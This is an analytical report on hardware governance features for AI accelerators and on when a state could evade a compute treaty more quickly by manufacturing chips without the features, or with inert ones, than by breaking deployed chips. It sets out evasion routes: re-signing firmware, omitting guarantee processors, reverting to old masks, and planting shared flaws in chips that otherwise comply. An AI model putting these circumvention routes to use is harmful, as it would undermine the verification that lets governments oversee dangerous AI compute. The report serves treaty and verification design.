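# Manufacturing AI Chips Without Governance Features Instead of Breaking Them

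## What are governance features on AI chips, and what does it mean to manufacture around them?

A governance feature is a mechanism built into or around an AI chip that reports, verifies or limits what the chip's owner does with it. Researchers also call it a hardware-enabled mechanism, or HEM. The chips in question are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line, which are specialised for training or running AI models. Researchers and legislators have proposed these features for purposes ranging from catching smugglers to enforcing a treaty on the most powerful AI systems.

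Suppose a state has promised under such a treaty that all its AI chips will carry governance features. Later it wants computing power that nobody else can see or limit. It could attack the chips it already owns, by opening them or breaking their software protections. Or it could make new chips without the features, or with features that do nothing. Making new chips takes time and requires a factory, or influence over someone else's. But the state doesn't have to defeat any security, because a tamper-proof enclosure protects only the chip inside it.

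No treaty of this kind is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the international proposals and found them still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. The proposals often focus on chips because computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and regulators can measure the computation.

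### The main kinds of feature

Location reporting estimates where a chip is. In the usual scheme, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A one-millisecond reply puts it within 150 kilometres. A chip can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem nearer as long as the key has never left the chip. Network delays loosen this bound. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it does not show who is renting the chip from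 abroad.

Usage metering counts the computation a chip performs, normally in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision common in training, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of peak would reach that threshold in about a month (10^25 divided by 4 × 10^18 a second is 2.5 million seconds). Inspectors could not detect this from any single chip's count, so a useful meter has to tie operations to a particular job, and inspectors have to be able to add up the counts across chips without double counting.

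Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. The cheapest adapts the performance counters already in an H100, but engineers designed those for debugging, and firmware can access them. A design by the researcher James Petrie spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each holding a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. The third option puts the meter in a separate processor, as in the FlexHEG design described below.

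A renewable operating licence is a signed permission that expires. The chip works, or works above some level of performance, only while it holds a valid one. A licensed chip eventually stops if it loses contact, whereas a chip that only reports its location can keep computing. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, was planning a similar measure, a bill that would keep unlicensed chips from booting up.

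Interconnect limits restrict how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, or how many it can exchange data with. Training a large model requires thousands of chips working together, so a fast chip with poor connections is much less useful for it. When US export rules set a threshold for chip-to-chip bandwidth in 2022, Nvidia produced the A800, a version of its A100 with that bandwidth cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A treaty could use interconnect limits to cap the size of a cluster while letting smaller groups of chips run at full speed.

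The most ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, combines all of these. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass. It can sign claims about a workload ("this model took less than a given number of FLOP") without disclosing the details, and it can enforce rules if the parties want that. A separate circuit monitors the enclosure. If someone tries to open it, the circuit wipes the secret keys and, in some configurations, destroys the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor could also require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the chip until the owner installs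 them.

Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can check it. They also say all parties would have to be satisfied with the monitoring of the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors. This condition matters here because even a perfect enclosure doesn't help if the factory never installs it.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Location reporting is the furthest along of these features, and it exists mainly as software. Nvidia describes its version, Fleet Intelligence, as a small program on the host computer that streams data about the GPUs to a cloud service, with a cryptographic check called attestation to verify their integrity. In December 2025 Nvidia presented the service as optional. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, but gave no start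 date. It put the tool's coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News reported that attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software only monitors GPUs, and Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia could not use it to switch off a smuggled chip.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would put this kind of obligation into US law. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but its representatives had privately told Foster, a cosponsor, that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last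 approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, as Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed that package every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

An exporter might be able to comply with the Chip Security Act without changing the chip at all. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have a year to impose the requirement. The Senate bill, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, also orders a study of stronger features, tamper prevention and workload verification, which the department could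 later make compulsory.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says location verification already works on H100s. Ansari lists metering among the mechanisms that are plausible in theory but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

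For now, there is little to manufacture around. The Act would cover chips sent to or moved within foreign countries under US export rules, but not an accelerator that China designs, makes and uses at home. The rest of the question concerns a future in which states have agreed on stronger features and had time to build them.

### How an AI chip is made

Production starts with design. Engineers describe in code what the chip should do, and software turns that description into a netlist, the list of circuit elements and the connections between them. More software and much manual work turn the netlist into a layout, the exact pattern of every layer. The engineers simulate and check the result for as long as they can, because mistakes become expensive at tape-out, when they release the finished design to manufacturing.

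A mask maker then produces the mask set, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip. An advanced chip needs dozens of these masks, and changing the circuit means making new ones. The factory usually belongs to a foundry, a company such as Taiwan's TSMC or China's SMIC that manufactures chips for other firms. The factory prints, etches and deposits layers on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. The process node, a generation of manufacturing named in nanometres (28 nm, 7 nm, 3 nm), determines how fine the patterns can be. Nodes with smaller numbers produce denser and more efficient chips. The newest nodes rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, whose machines only the Dutch company ASML sells.

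A finished wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100. The foundry or a contractor tests each one electrically, cuts up the wafer and discards the failures. The working processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data as fast as an accelerator needs it. HBM comes from other factories, mostly owned by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the HBM stacks into one unit. After another round of tests, a server maker mounts the units on boards and adds networking, power and cooling. Governance features can be added at several stages: a circuit during design, a secret key around the time of testing, and an enclosure near the end.

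### Breakout time and detection time

Two terms from nuclear arms control are useful for judging how dangerous this is. Breakout time is how long a state takes to get a prohibited capability after deciding to violate an agreement. Detection time is how long it takes, once the violation starts, for other parties to know of it with enough confidence to act.

A state that wants material for a nuclear bomb can divert it from a plant it has declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Breakout may take only weeks or months because the equipment is already running, but inspectors measure the material and monitor the plant with cameras. The state can instead build an undeclared plant, which takes years, and hope nobody finds it. Iran tried this at Fordow, an enrichment site inside a mountain. It hid the site from inspectors for some time, but Western governments exposed it in September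 2009, about two years before it enriched any uranium, so they still had time to respond.

Breaking the features on deployed chips resembles diverting nuclear material from a declared plant, because the state already has the hardware and inspectors know where it should be. Building a secret chip factory resembles building Fordow, Iran's once-secret enrichment plant. A state that already makes compliant chips has an option between these two: it can make a non-compliant design in a declared factory. This avoids years of construction, but inspectors may be watching the factory.

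The other parties care about how much warning they get, which is *B* − *s* − *D*. Here *B* is the breakout time, *s* is the time from the decision to the first act that breaks the agreement, and *D* is the time from that act to its detection. If a project takes 24 months, the first violation comes at month 6, and others are sure of it 12 months later, they have 6 months of warning. The length of *s* depends on what the treaty covers. If it bans only the manufacture of non-compliant chips, a state can finish the whole design before violating anything, but if it also requires states to register their designs, the first violation comes much sooner.

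Defining breakout also requires a threshold for how much computing capacity counts. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, but AI has no agreed counterpart. The natural unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. The 10,000 chips in the metering example would take fewer than 200 wafers if every processor worked, and a large plant processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. The leading AI companies' clusters are many times larger than that example, so a state that wanted to match them would have to make, package and power far more chips.

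### Three outcomes and three kinds of state

A state that manufactures around a governance feature can either omit it from the new chip or include an inert version, which is physically present but does not do its job. An inspector who looks only for the part will find the inert version. Both approaches differ from defeating a working feature after the chip leaves the factory. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, on the model of IAEA safeguards, because no device can be absolutely tamper-proof. That standard suits features that somebody defeats later, but a chip that never had a working feature shows no signs of tampering because nobody tampered with it.

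How long the route takes depends mostly on what the state can make. Leading-edge fabrication means production at the newest nodes, using EUV lithography. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have it on their territory, though some of the American plants belong to TSMC and depend on its engineers. Trailing-edge fabrication means production at older nodes, without EUV. China is the most important case, because export controls have kept EUV machines from its foundries and SMIC has had to make its best chips with older equipment. Most other states cannot make useful AI accelerators and buy what they need.

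A state may control a chip design team without controlling a factory. Nvidia owns no foundry and has relied on TSMC, which made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Such a team needs a foundry that is willing to manufacture its design or doesn't know whose design it is manufacturing. The second case may already have happened. CSIS relays the allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

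## When is making new chips faster than breaking the ones already deployed?

A state that physically attacks its deployed chips has to repeat most of the work on every chip. Someone has to remove the chip from its server, get past the enclosure, alter the hardware and check that it still computes. Changing the design takes about the same work whether the factory then makes a thousand chips or a million. So the more chips a state needs, the more attractive it is to make new ones, unless the state finds an attack that works on all its deployed chips at once.

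### Why physical attacks scale badly

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting, and mostly attack the logic, for example by modifying firmware or disguising a workload. Well-funded non-state groups can also physically attack selected chips, for example by working out a secret key from a chip's power use. States have semiconductor laboratories that can edit individual circuits or reverse-engineer a whole chip. Ansari argues that even states cannot do this at scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible". Ansari considers it a more serious threat that a state could compromise the design, packaging or fabrication of a chip, which would affect the whole production run.

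"Thousands" is probably too low a limit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), the source of the security-block design described earlier, aims to protect groups of 10,000 or more chips, mainly against a secret project with a $1 billion budget. That budget allows $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, about three times the price of an H100 in 2025. The H100 price is based on the figure of $500,000 for 16 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. The same budget allows $10,000 per chip for 100,000 chips and only $1,000 per chip for a million. A state could spend more than $1 billion, so it could plausibly pay to break 10,000 chips if it had enough laboratories and skilled staff. Ansari's argument is much stronger for hundreds of thousands of chips.

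*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the FlexHEG series, lists the success rate among the factors that decide whether hardware attacks scale, along with equipment, time and cost per chip. If half of all attempts trigger a self-destruct mechanism, a state needs 200,000 chips to end up with 100,000 working ones.

Petrie's design deliberately makes each chip more work to break. An attacker has to disable most of the security blocks without damaging the logic around them. If each chip has 10,000 blocks and each block takes one edit to disable, the attacker needs more than 5,000 edits per chip, or over 50 million for 10,000 chips. A state that makes its own chips can avoid these edits by leaving the blocks out.

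### The exception is a flaw that every chip shares

Some attacks need no work on individual chips. A state might find a firmware bug that lets software switch the governance feature off, or steal the private keys that sign operating licences. Petrie notes that a thief with those keys could issue unlimited valid licences, and proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys would limit the damage from one theft but not eliminate it.

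The likelihood of such a flaw depends on how much work goes into the features before a treaty relies on them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect mechanisms built into the AI chip itself to have "irreparable design flaws" unless the parties make a major effort, which could include replacing millions of insecure chips. *Technical Options* adds that a state that has openly broken its commitments could assign thousands of experts to find a flaw, then exploit it across its entire fleet.

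A shared flaw can also reduce the warning others get. The state can search for one in a laboratory, on a few chips it owns, and keep it secret if it finds one. The other parties can't patch a flaw they don't know about, and they may not discover it until thousands of chips are running without limits.

### A time model for both routes

The time to make *N* chips is roughly

T(N) = design + masks + wafer processing + packaging + N/r

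where *r* is the number of working chips the state finishes per month:

r = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield

The first four terms are the lead time before the first chip appears, and the last is how long the production line must then run. A die is one processor cut from a wafer, and the yield is the fraction of dies that work. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and 70% of them work, 2,000 wafers a month produce 84,000 chips, or about one million a year. That would be a small part of a large plant's output.

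Adding up the terms overstates the total time because some stages overlap. A factory starts new wafers every day, so the processing time counts only once, not once per batch. Packaging can begin on the first finished wafers while later ones are still in the factory. Printing can start when the masks for the lowest layers are ready, since the wafers won't reach the upper layers for weeks. The state can also buy HBM and build a data centre while its engineers are still designing the chip.

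Other steps can't start until earlier ones finish. The mask maker needs a finished pattern, and dies can't be packaged until their wafer is finished. If the first chips have a serious mistake, the project has to repeat mask making and wafer processing, and pay for both again, at least for the layers that change.

Two more corrections can lengthen the estimate. If packaging or HBM supply is slower than the wafer line, that slower rate sets *r*. T(N) also leaves out the time between packaging the chips and having a working cluster. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a data set from the research group Epoch AI, chips can take weeks or months after delivery to start running in a data centre.

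Breaking *N* chips takes *R* + *N*/*b* months, where *R* is the time needed to develop a reliable attack and *b* is the number of chips the state can break per month. Nobody has measured *b*, because nobody has yet built the stronger features. The table below therefore uses round numbers: 12 months of lead time for making chips, six months to develop an attack, and two guesses for *b*.

| Chips wanted | Making, 84,000 a month | Breaking, 1,000 a month | Breaking, 10,000 a month |
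|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.1 months | 16 months | 7 months |
| 100,000 | 13.2 months | 106 months | 16 months |
| 1,000,000 | 23.9 months | 1,006 months | 106 months |

With these inputs, the two routes take equally long at about 6,000 chips if the state breaks 1,000 a month, and at about 68,000 if it breaks 10,000 a month. Breaking is faster below that number and making is faster above it. The crossover is very sensitive to *b*, the input we know least about, but for a million chips making is much faster in both cases. A flaw that works remotely on every chip takes six months in this example for any number up to the size of the state's fleet. This is faster than everything else in the table, except for small numbers of chips, where physical attacks take about as long.

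### How much does one million chips a year add?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips, although their figure seems to count H100-equivalents and misses some hardware. If a state makes one million chips a year without governance features, each equal to an H100, it will have made the equivalent of about 5% of that stock after one year and 10% after two. This assumes the rest of the stock stays the same size, which might be roughly true under a treaty that lets members make chips only to replace old ones.

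Without such a limit, the share would be smaller. The 20 million figure is for the end of 2025, and Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total would reach 66 million a year later, and the state's million would be only 1.5% of it. Figures in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply a stock of very roughly 44 million by July 2026, which fits this trend.

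A million a year is also a lot for most producers. According to Voronoi's *Ranked: The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. At that pace, Huawei would ship about half a million a year.

The state's share of computing power rises in proportion to the speed of the chips it makes. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data, so a million chips of that speed would be 11.5% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, instead of 5%. An older production process would lower the share, since each chip would do less and more of them might fail.

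But the share of world compute may be the wrong measure. If a violation needs only 100,000 H100-equivalents, the production line in the example delivers them five weeks after the first chip, or in just over two weeks if each chip is as fast as a TPUv7. That is 0.5% of the 2025 stock, but it is enough for very large training runs. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. If the work divides perfectly, 100,000 would need about three hours, and would reach 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, in 12 days. Real clusters lose some speed to communication and failures, but not enough to change the conclusion. Because a threshold of this kind makes *N* small, nearly all of T(N) is lead time.

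It also matters how many chips the state already has, because it can only break chips it holds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about one million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips. If all of those had governance features, a perfect attack would free about as much computing power as one year of production in the example. The five largest American cloud and internet companies owned over 70%, or some 14 million. It would take 14 years to make that many at a million a year. So a shared flaw is worth far more to the United States than to China, relative to what each could gain by making new chips. (Almost all of today's stock lacks strong features, so any chips a state hid before the agreement would be a third source.)

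### Would others have time to react?

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider an agreement in which chips enforce common rules that no state can change alone. They accept that no mechanism would stop a state with independent chip production from going back to making chips that don't enforce the rules. But they argue that such a state could only "gradually exit" the agreement, which would "give others a chance to react".

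This argument is good if the state needs a large share of the world's computing power. In the stock-and-flow example, a year of production gives it only 5%, and a factory running for a year is hard to miss. The argument is weaker if 100,000 H100-equivalents are enough, because the state can make that many in five weeks. Almost all the warning then has to come earlier, from the masks and the first wafers, or from the design if the treaty covers it.

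They also need a useful way to respond to the warning. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several measures against chip manufacturing, including restrictions on equipment and materials, factory inspections and verified shutdowns. A state that is leaving the agreement is unlikely to cooperate with inspections or a shutdown, so the other parties would probably have to rely on restricting equipment and materials. These restrictions would have some effect because no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, as Aarne and Petrie point out. They suggest the parties could deliberately keep it that way.

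Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. They expect that in the worst case the parties could halt production of new chips, since it depends on only a handful of factories and suppliers. However, they assess technical feasibility and leave out sovereignty, which is the main obstacle when the factory belongs to the state that is cheating. Supply cuts also take time to work. Machines already installed keep running, and a state that has stockpiled HBM and wafers could finish a 100,000-chip run before it ran short.

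Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets an executive council cap annual chip production before any violation, so that no party builds up enough spare capacity for a rapid breakout. It also treats sales of chipmaking equipment more strictly than sales of chips, because a state might join, build a supply chain and then withdraw. In the model, these measures keep *r* low, but they do little to delay the first chip from an existing production line.

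Whether the other states could respond with their own computing power depends on the type of agreement. If the chips only verify what their owners do, the other states can abandon their limits at once and use all their computing power. If the chips enforce the rules, the other states' chips stay locked. Aarne and Petrie's basic version requires every major party to sign a rule change, so the departing state could keep those chips locked by refusing to sign. They raise this problem for a state that has secretly found a flaw in the chips, but it also applies to one that has made unguarded chips. The other states would have to break the governance features on their own chips or start making unguarded ones, months behind the departing state.

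### Which route wins

Breaking deployed chips is the better choice for a state that has many chips with governance features and finds a flaw they all share. Even without such a flaw, it can be the better choice if the state needs only a few thousand chips. Of the two options, only breaking is available to a state that can neither make chips nor get someone else to make them. But physical tampering may leave marks that inspectors can find, so a state that wants to avoid detection has to either tamper only with chips it can claim were lost or had failed, or use a flaw that leaves no trace.

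Making new chips is faster when the state needs hundreds of thousands of them, has found no flaw shared by the deployed chips, and already runs a suitable production line. It is also harder to keep secret. Aarne and Petrie expect that even imperfect oversight of production would make secretly compromising the factory harder than other attacks. That seems plausible while many foreign inspectors are in the factory, but a state ready to leave the agreement openly can expel them.

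A state could pursue both routes at once. Design work is cheap compared with production, so one team could design a chip without governance features while another looks for flaws in the deployed ones, and the state could use whichever route is ready first. It could also combine the two. *Technical Options* notes that stealing sensitive data may require breaking only one device, whereas escaping licence limits may require modifying thousands or millions. A state could therefore break a single chip to extract a powerful AI model, then run the model on new chips that have no restrictions.

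The most worrying case is a state putting a flaw into chips that otherwise comply. *Technical Options* warns that states may help design and manufacture the guarantee hardware, and could introduce subtle weaknesses that are very hard to rule out. These chips would enter declared data centres and count as compliant for years. When the state decided to leave the agreement, it could free all of them from their restrictions at once. The gradual exit that Aarne and Petrie describe would not apply, because the state would already have built up its stock in full view of the inspectors.

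## What has to change in a chip for the feature to be missing or inert?

What has to change depends mainly on where the feature is implemented. If it consists of software and settings, a state that controls the chipmaker can disable it without changing the circuit. If it is part of the circuit, the state needs new masks and then has to wait for new wafers.

### Firmware and settings

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on small processors inside a chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that new firmware could add a renewable operating licence to existing accelerators. Two protections prevent an owner from simply replacing that code. Secure boot allows a chip to run only firmware with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection blocks versions older than the one recorded in the chip's secure memory.

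Both protections work against a customer but not against a state that controls the manufacturer, because the manufacturer holds the signing key and can sign any firmware. To make the feature inert, the state only has to write and test different firmware and change what its staff load at the end of production, which might take weeks. It can also do this by changing the keys and switches that the factory stores in one-time-programmable memory after making the chip. In both cases, the masks, wafers and packaging stay the same, and the feature's hardware is still in place.

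In Petrie's design, the public key used to check licences is built into the circuit, which avoids part of this problem. If the factory wrote the key after manufacture, someone could deliberately write the wrong one. Because the key is built in, a state that wants a different one needs at least one new mask.

### A separate processor and enclosure

FlexHEG's guarantee processor and enclosure can be separate parts that a factory adds around a finished AI chip. A state that controls assembly can then leave them out without making new masks for the AI chip. It may have to redesign the circuit board and cooling, or the package if the guarantee processor shares one with the AI chip. *Technical Options* acknowledges that added-on hardware may be easier to separate from the accelerator, and that someone could divert some chips before they get a guarantee processor.

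How much redesign this takes depends on whether the AI chip can work without the guarantee processor. In one design, that processor is part of the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to the rest of the cluster. This is attractive because data-centre operators can already swap the controller, as Amazon does in its version of Nvidia's NVL72 racks. But this also makes it easy to replace the controller with an ordinary one, which would do the networking just as well.

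Designers could make the AI chip depend on its enclosure, for example by encrypting the chip's firmware with a key that only an intact enclosure can produce. *Technical Options* points out that an attacker who got the unencrypted firmware once could unlock every device, and that a single employee could leak it. A state that controls the manufacturer already has the unencrypted firmware.

### One security block on the die

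If the feature is a block on the AI chip's own die, the same masks print the block and everything around it, so the state can't leave the block out at a later step. It has to change the design, check it, order new masks, process new wafers, and package and test the resulting chips.

The size of the design change depends on what else the block containing the feature does. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, leading AI chips have no region reserved for security, and Nvidia's GPUs use a system processor that also handles other tasks. Security experts interviewed for that paper often said a dedicated region would be easier to secure. It would also be easier to leave out, since little else on the chip would depend on it. A state can't remove a shared processor without losing its other functions, but it may be able to change the firmware instead, which is much faster.

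Making a block inert may also take a smaller change than removing it, because the block's own circuits can stay where they are.

### Thousands of blocks across the die

Petrie's distributed design is the hardest of the four to manufacture around. Nearly all of each block is the circuit that checks a licence's signature. A compact version of that circuit takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. The random number generator adds only about 70.

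Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is barely enough for a block that has defences against power measurement and deliberately induced faults. But even if each block needed five times as many, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%.

The blocks are still hard to remove, because each one also does a small job the chip needs. It might add numbers, or act as a switch that sends data left if the first bit of an address is 0 and right if it is 1. Petrie puts the transistors for this job right next to the ones that check the licence. If a state simply deleted the blocks, it would also delete 10,000 adders and switches, and the chip would produce garbage.

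A state that has the original design files can put the missing logic back. The logic is simple, and the blocks are copies of a few designs, so engineers could revise each design once and have their software rebuild the netlist and layout. Petrie recommends several kinds of block, with different cryptography and physical layouts, but that might mean a dozen revisions rather than 10,000. So the distributed design adds much more work for someone editing finished chips than for the people who designed them.

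A state that controls only the factory is in a worse position. It has the customer's layout but would first have to work out which of the layout's billions of shapes belong to security blocks.

Even the original designers have to repeat the layout and much of the checking. They have to confirm that signals still arrive on time throughout the chip, though removing the blocks should rarely cause problems if they were placed where signals have time to spare, as Petrie recommends. The designers also have to make sure they found every block. Each one starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on, so a block they missed would fail immediately and could corrupt the computation.

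### Small revisions, full revisions and new designs

The lowest layers of a chip form its transistors, and the metal layers above connect them. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, distinguishes revisions that change only the metal layers from those that also change the transistors. Engineers prepare for metal-only revisions by scattering spare circuits across the chip, which they can connect later if they find a bug. *Metal ECO flow*, an online tutorial, says that a complete set may have around 100 masks, and that a metal-only revision usually replaces two to four of them.

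Mask sets have become much more expensive with each generation. When the industry was moving to 3 nm, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a set cost over $1 million at 28 nm and over $10 million at 7 nm, and expected one to cost about $40 million at 3 nm. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gives an estimate of more than $30 million at 2 nm.

If a set of 100 masks costs $40 million, replacing two to four would cost $0.8 million to $1.6 million at the average price per mask. Wadhwa and Gupta (2015), in *Metal ECO implementation using Mask Programmable cells*, also say that wiring-only revisions save millions. But the average is misleading because the lower layers have the finest patterns and the most expensive masks. A commenter on a SemiAnalysis article, who has chip-industry experience, says revisions at advanced nodes usually change the transistors and most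 of the lower wiring, so they cost nearly as much as a new set.

None of this would deter a state. Spread over 100,000 chips, a $40 million mask set adds $400 to the cost of each.

Time is the bigger constraint. Krishna and colleagues say a new chip normally takes 18 to 36 months and more than $400 million to reach tape-out, with a team of hundreds that usually starts from an existing design. OpenAI was faster with Jalapeño, its first AI accelerator, developed with Broadcom. It says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos count about 16 months from the first hiring (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026). A state with an experienced design team wouldn't need the extra months between hiring and initial design.

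Jalapeño also gives a rough idea of how long a revision takes. OpenAI taped out the first version in November 2025, and by late August 2026 a second version, with about 25% better performance per watt, was already in the factory. So the revision took at most nine months, and the engineers probably spent some of that time waiting for the first chips. Removing a governance feature from a finished design seems like about as much work, or less, unless the feature is spread across the whole die.

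Public figures for mask delivery time alone are hard to find. By late August OpenAI had been testing working chips for three months, according to Shan and colleagues, which implies about six months from tape-out to first silicon. That includes mask making, wafer processing and packaging, so mask delivery must take well under six months. A wiring-only revision can be quicker still, because factories often finish the transistors on a batch of wafers and hold most of the wafers back until the first chips pass their tests. A state could put the new wiring on those wafers and skip the early steps.

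### Going back to an older chip

A state that made accelerators before the agreement may not need to design a new chip. It already has tested designs without governance features, and perhaps the masks to print them. Reusing both removes the design and mask terms from T(N), the time to make *N* chips, and leaves wafer processing, packaging and however long the production line has to run.

The state loses performance by doing this. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell. A workload that takes 20 megawatts on Rubin would take 108 on Blackwell, and a data centre that draws that much power is harder to supply and to hide. The comparison relies on Nvidia's own performance claims and covers running models, not training them, so the gap for training could be different.

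*Technical Options* cites Epoch AI data suggesting that a generation of chips stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Older chips would stay useful longer if the world's computing power grew more slowly. A treaty that capped chip production would probably slow that growth, so the shortcut would work for longer when states are relying on governance features.

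If the parties add governance features to the next revision of a chip already in production, a state can go back to the previous revision and lose almost no performance. The loss grows only as new generations with the features outperform that older version.

The parties could require states to hand over or destroy their old masks, but masks are made from data files, and nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. A state with a hidden copy would have to buy new masks and wait for them, but it wouldn't have to redo the design work. The state would face a bigger obstacle if the factory had converted its old production lines, or if suppliers had stopped making the memory the older chip uses.

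### How much AI agents shorten the work

AI has already made chip design faster, mainly in the stages before tape-out. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent from the start-up Verkor that, in December 2025, took a small processor from a 219-word specification to a finished layout in 12 hours. The processor was about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011.

A new version of the agent, using models released in April 2026, took 80 hours to design a much larger circuit, an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units for one part of running a language model. The agent chose the architecture, wrote and tested the design, and laid it out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. As a custom 16 nm chip, the design would cover about 5.7 square millimetres, compared with 814 for an H100, so it is still far from a complete data-centre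 accelerator.

Another of Verkor's tests is closer to what a violating state would need. Engineers gave the agent an existing network switch design and detailed instructions for adding a major function. The agent took about four hours, including a simulation of some 23,000 data packets, judging by the relative runtimes that Krishna and colleagues report. They also say restructuring a design is routine for the agent but can be slow and error-prone for human engineers. Removing a governance feature from a chip is the same kind of work, but on a design thousands of times larger.

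Agents can also design analog circuits, which chips need for things like clock signals and which usually take a lot of manual work. In experiments reported in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), agents designed a data converter and a clock generator, and the stages from schematic to final checks took hours or a few days.

Verification has become faster but remains a large part of the job. The Verkor agent used more of its computing budget on checking the design and getting its signals to arrive on time than on anything else. For the language-model accelerator, it could run only a short test of the full system because it had too few simulation servers. Human review was the main bottleneck. A chip bug can't be patched like a software bug, so a state would take a large risk by sending an AI-written revision to the factory without careful review.

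Commercial tools are moving in the same direction. Synopsys, a major supplier of chip-design software, plans to make seven design agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). But these agents and their competitors from Cadence and Siemens still depend on the older design tools, according to Downing (2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). A state would still need those tools, although it might need fewer engineers who knew about the project.

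Jalapeño is the best evidence for full-size accelerators. OpenAI credits AI with shortening the design, measurement and verification cycles and shrinking the arithmetic circuits. Its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) said only that its models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". The chip still took about six months to arrive after tape-out. OpenAI plans to start deploying it by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output to come at the end of 2027.

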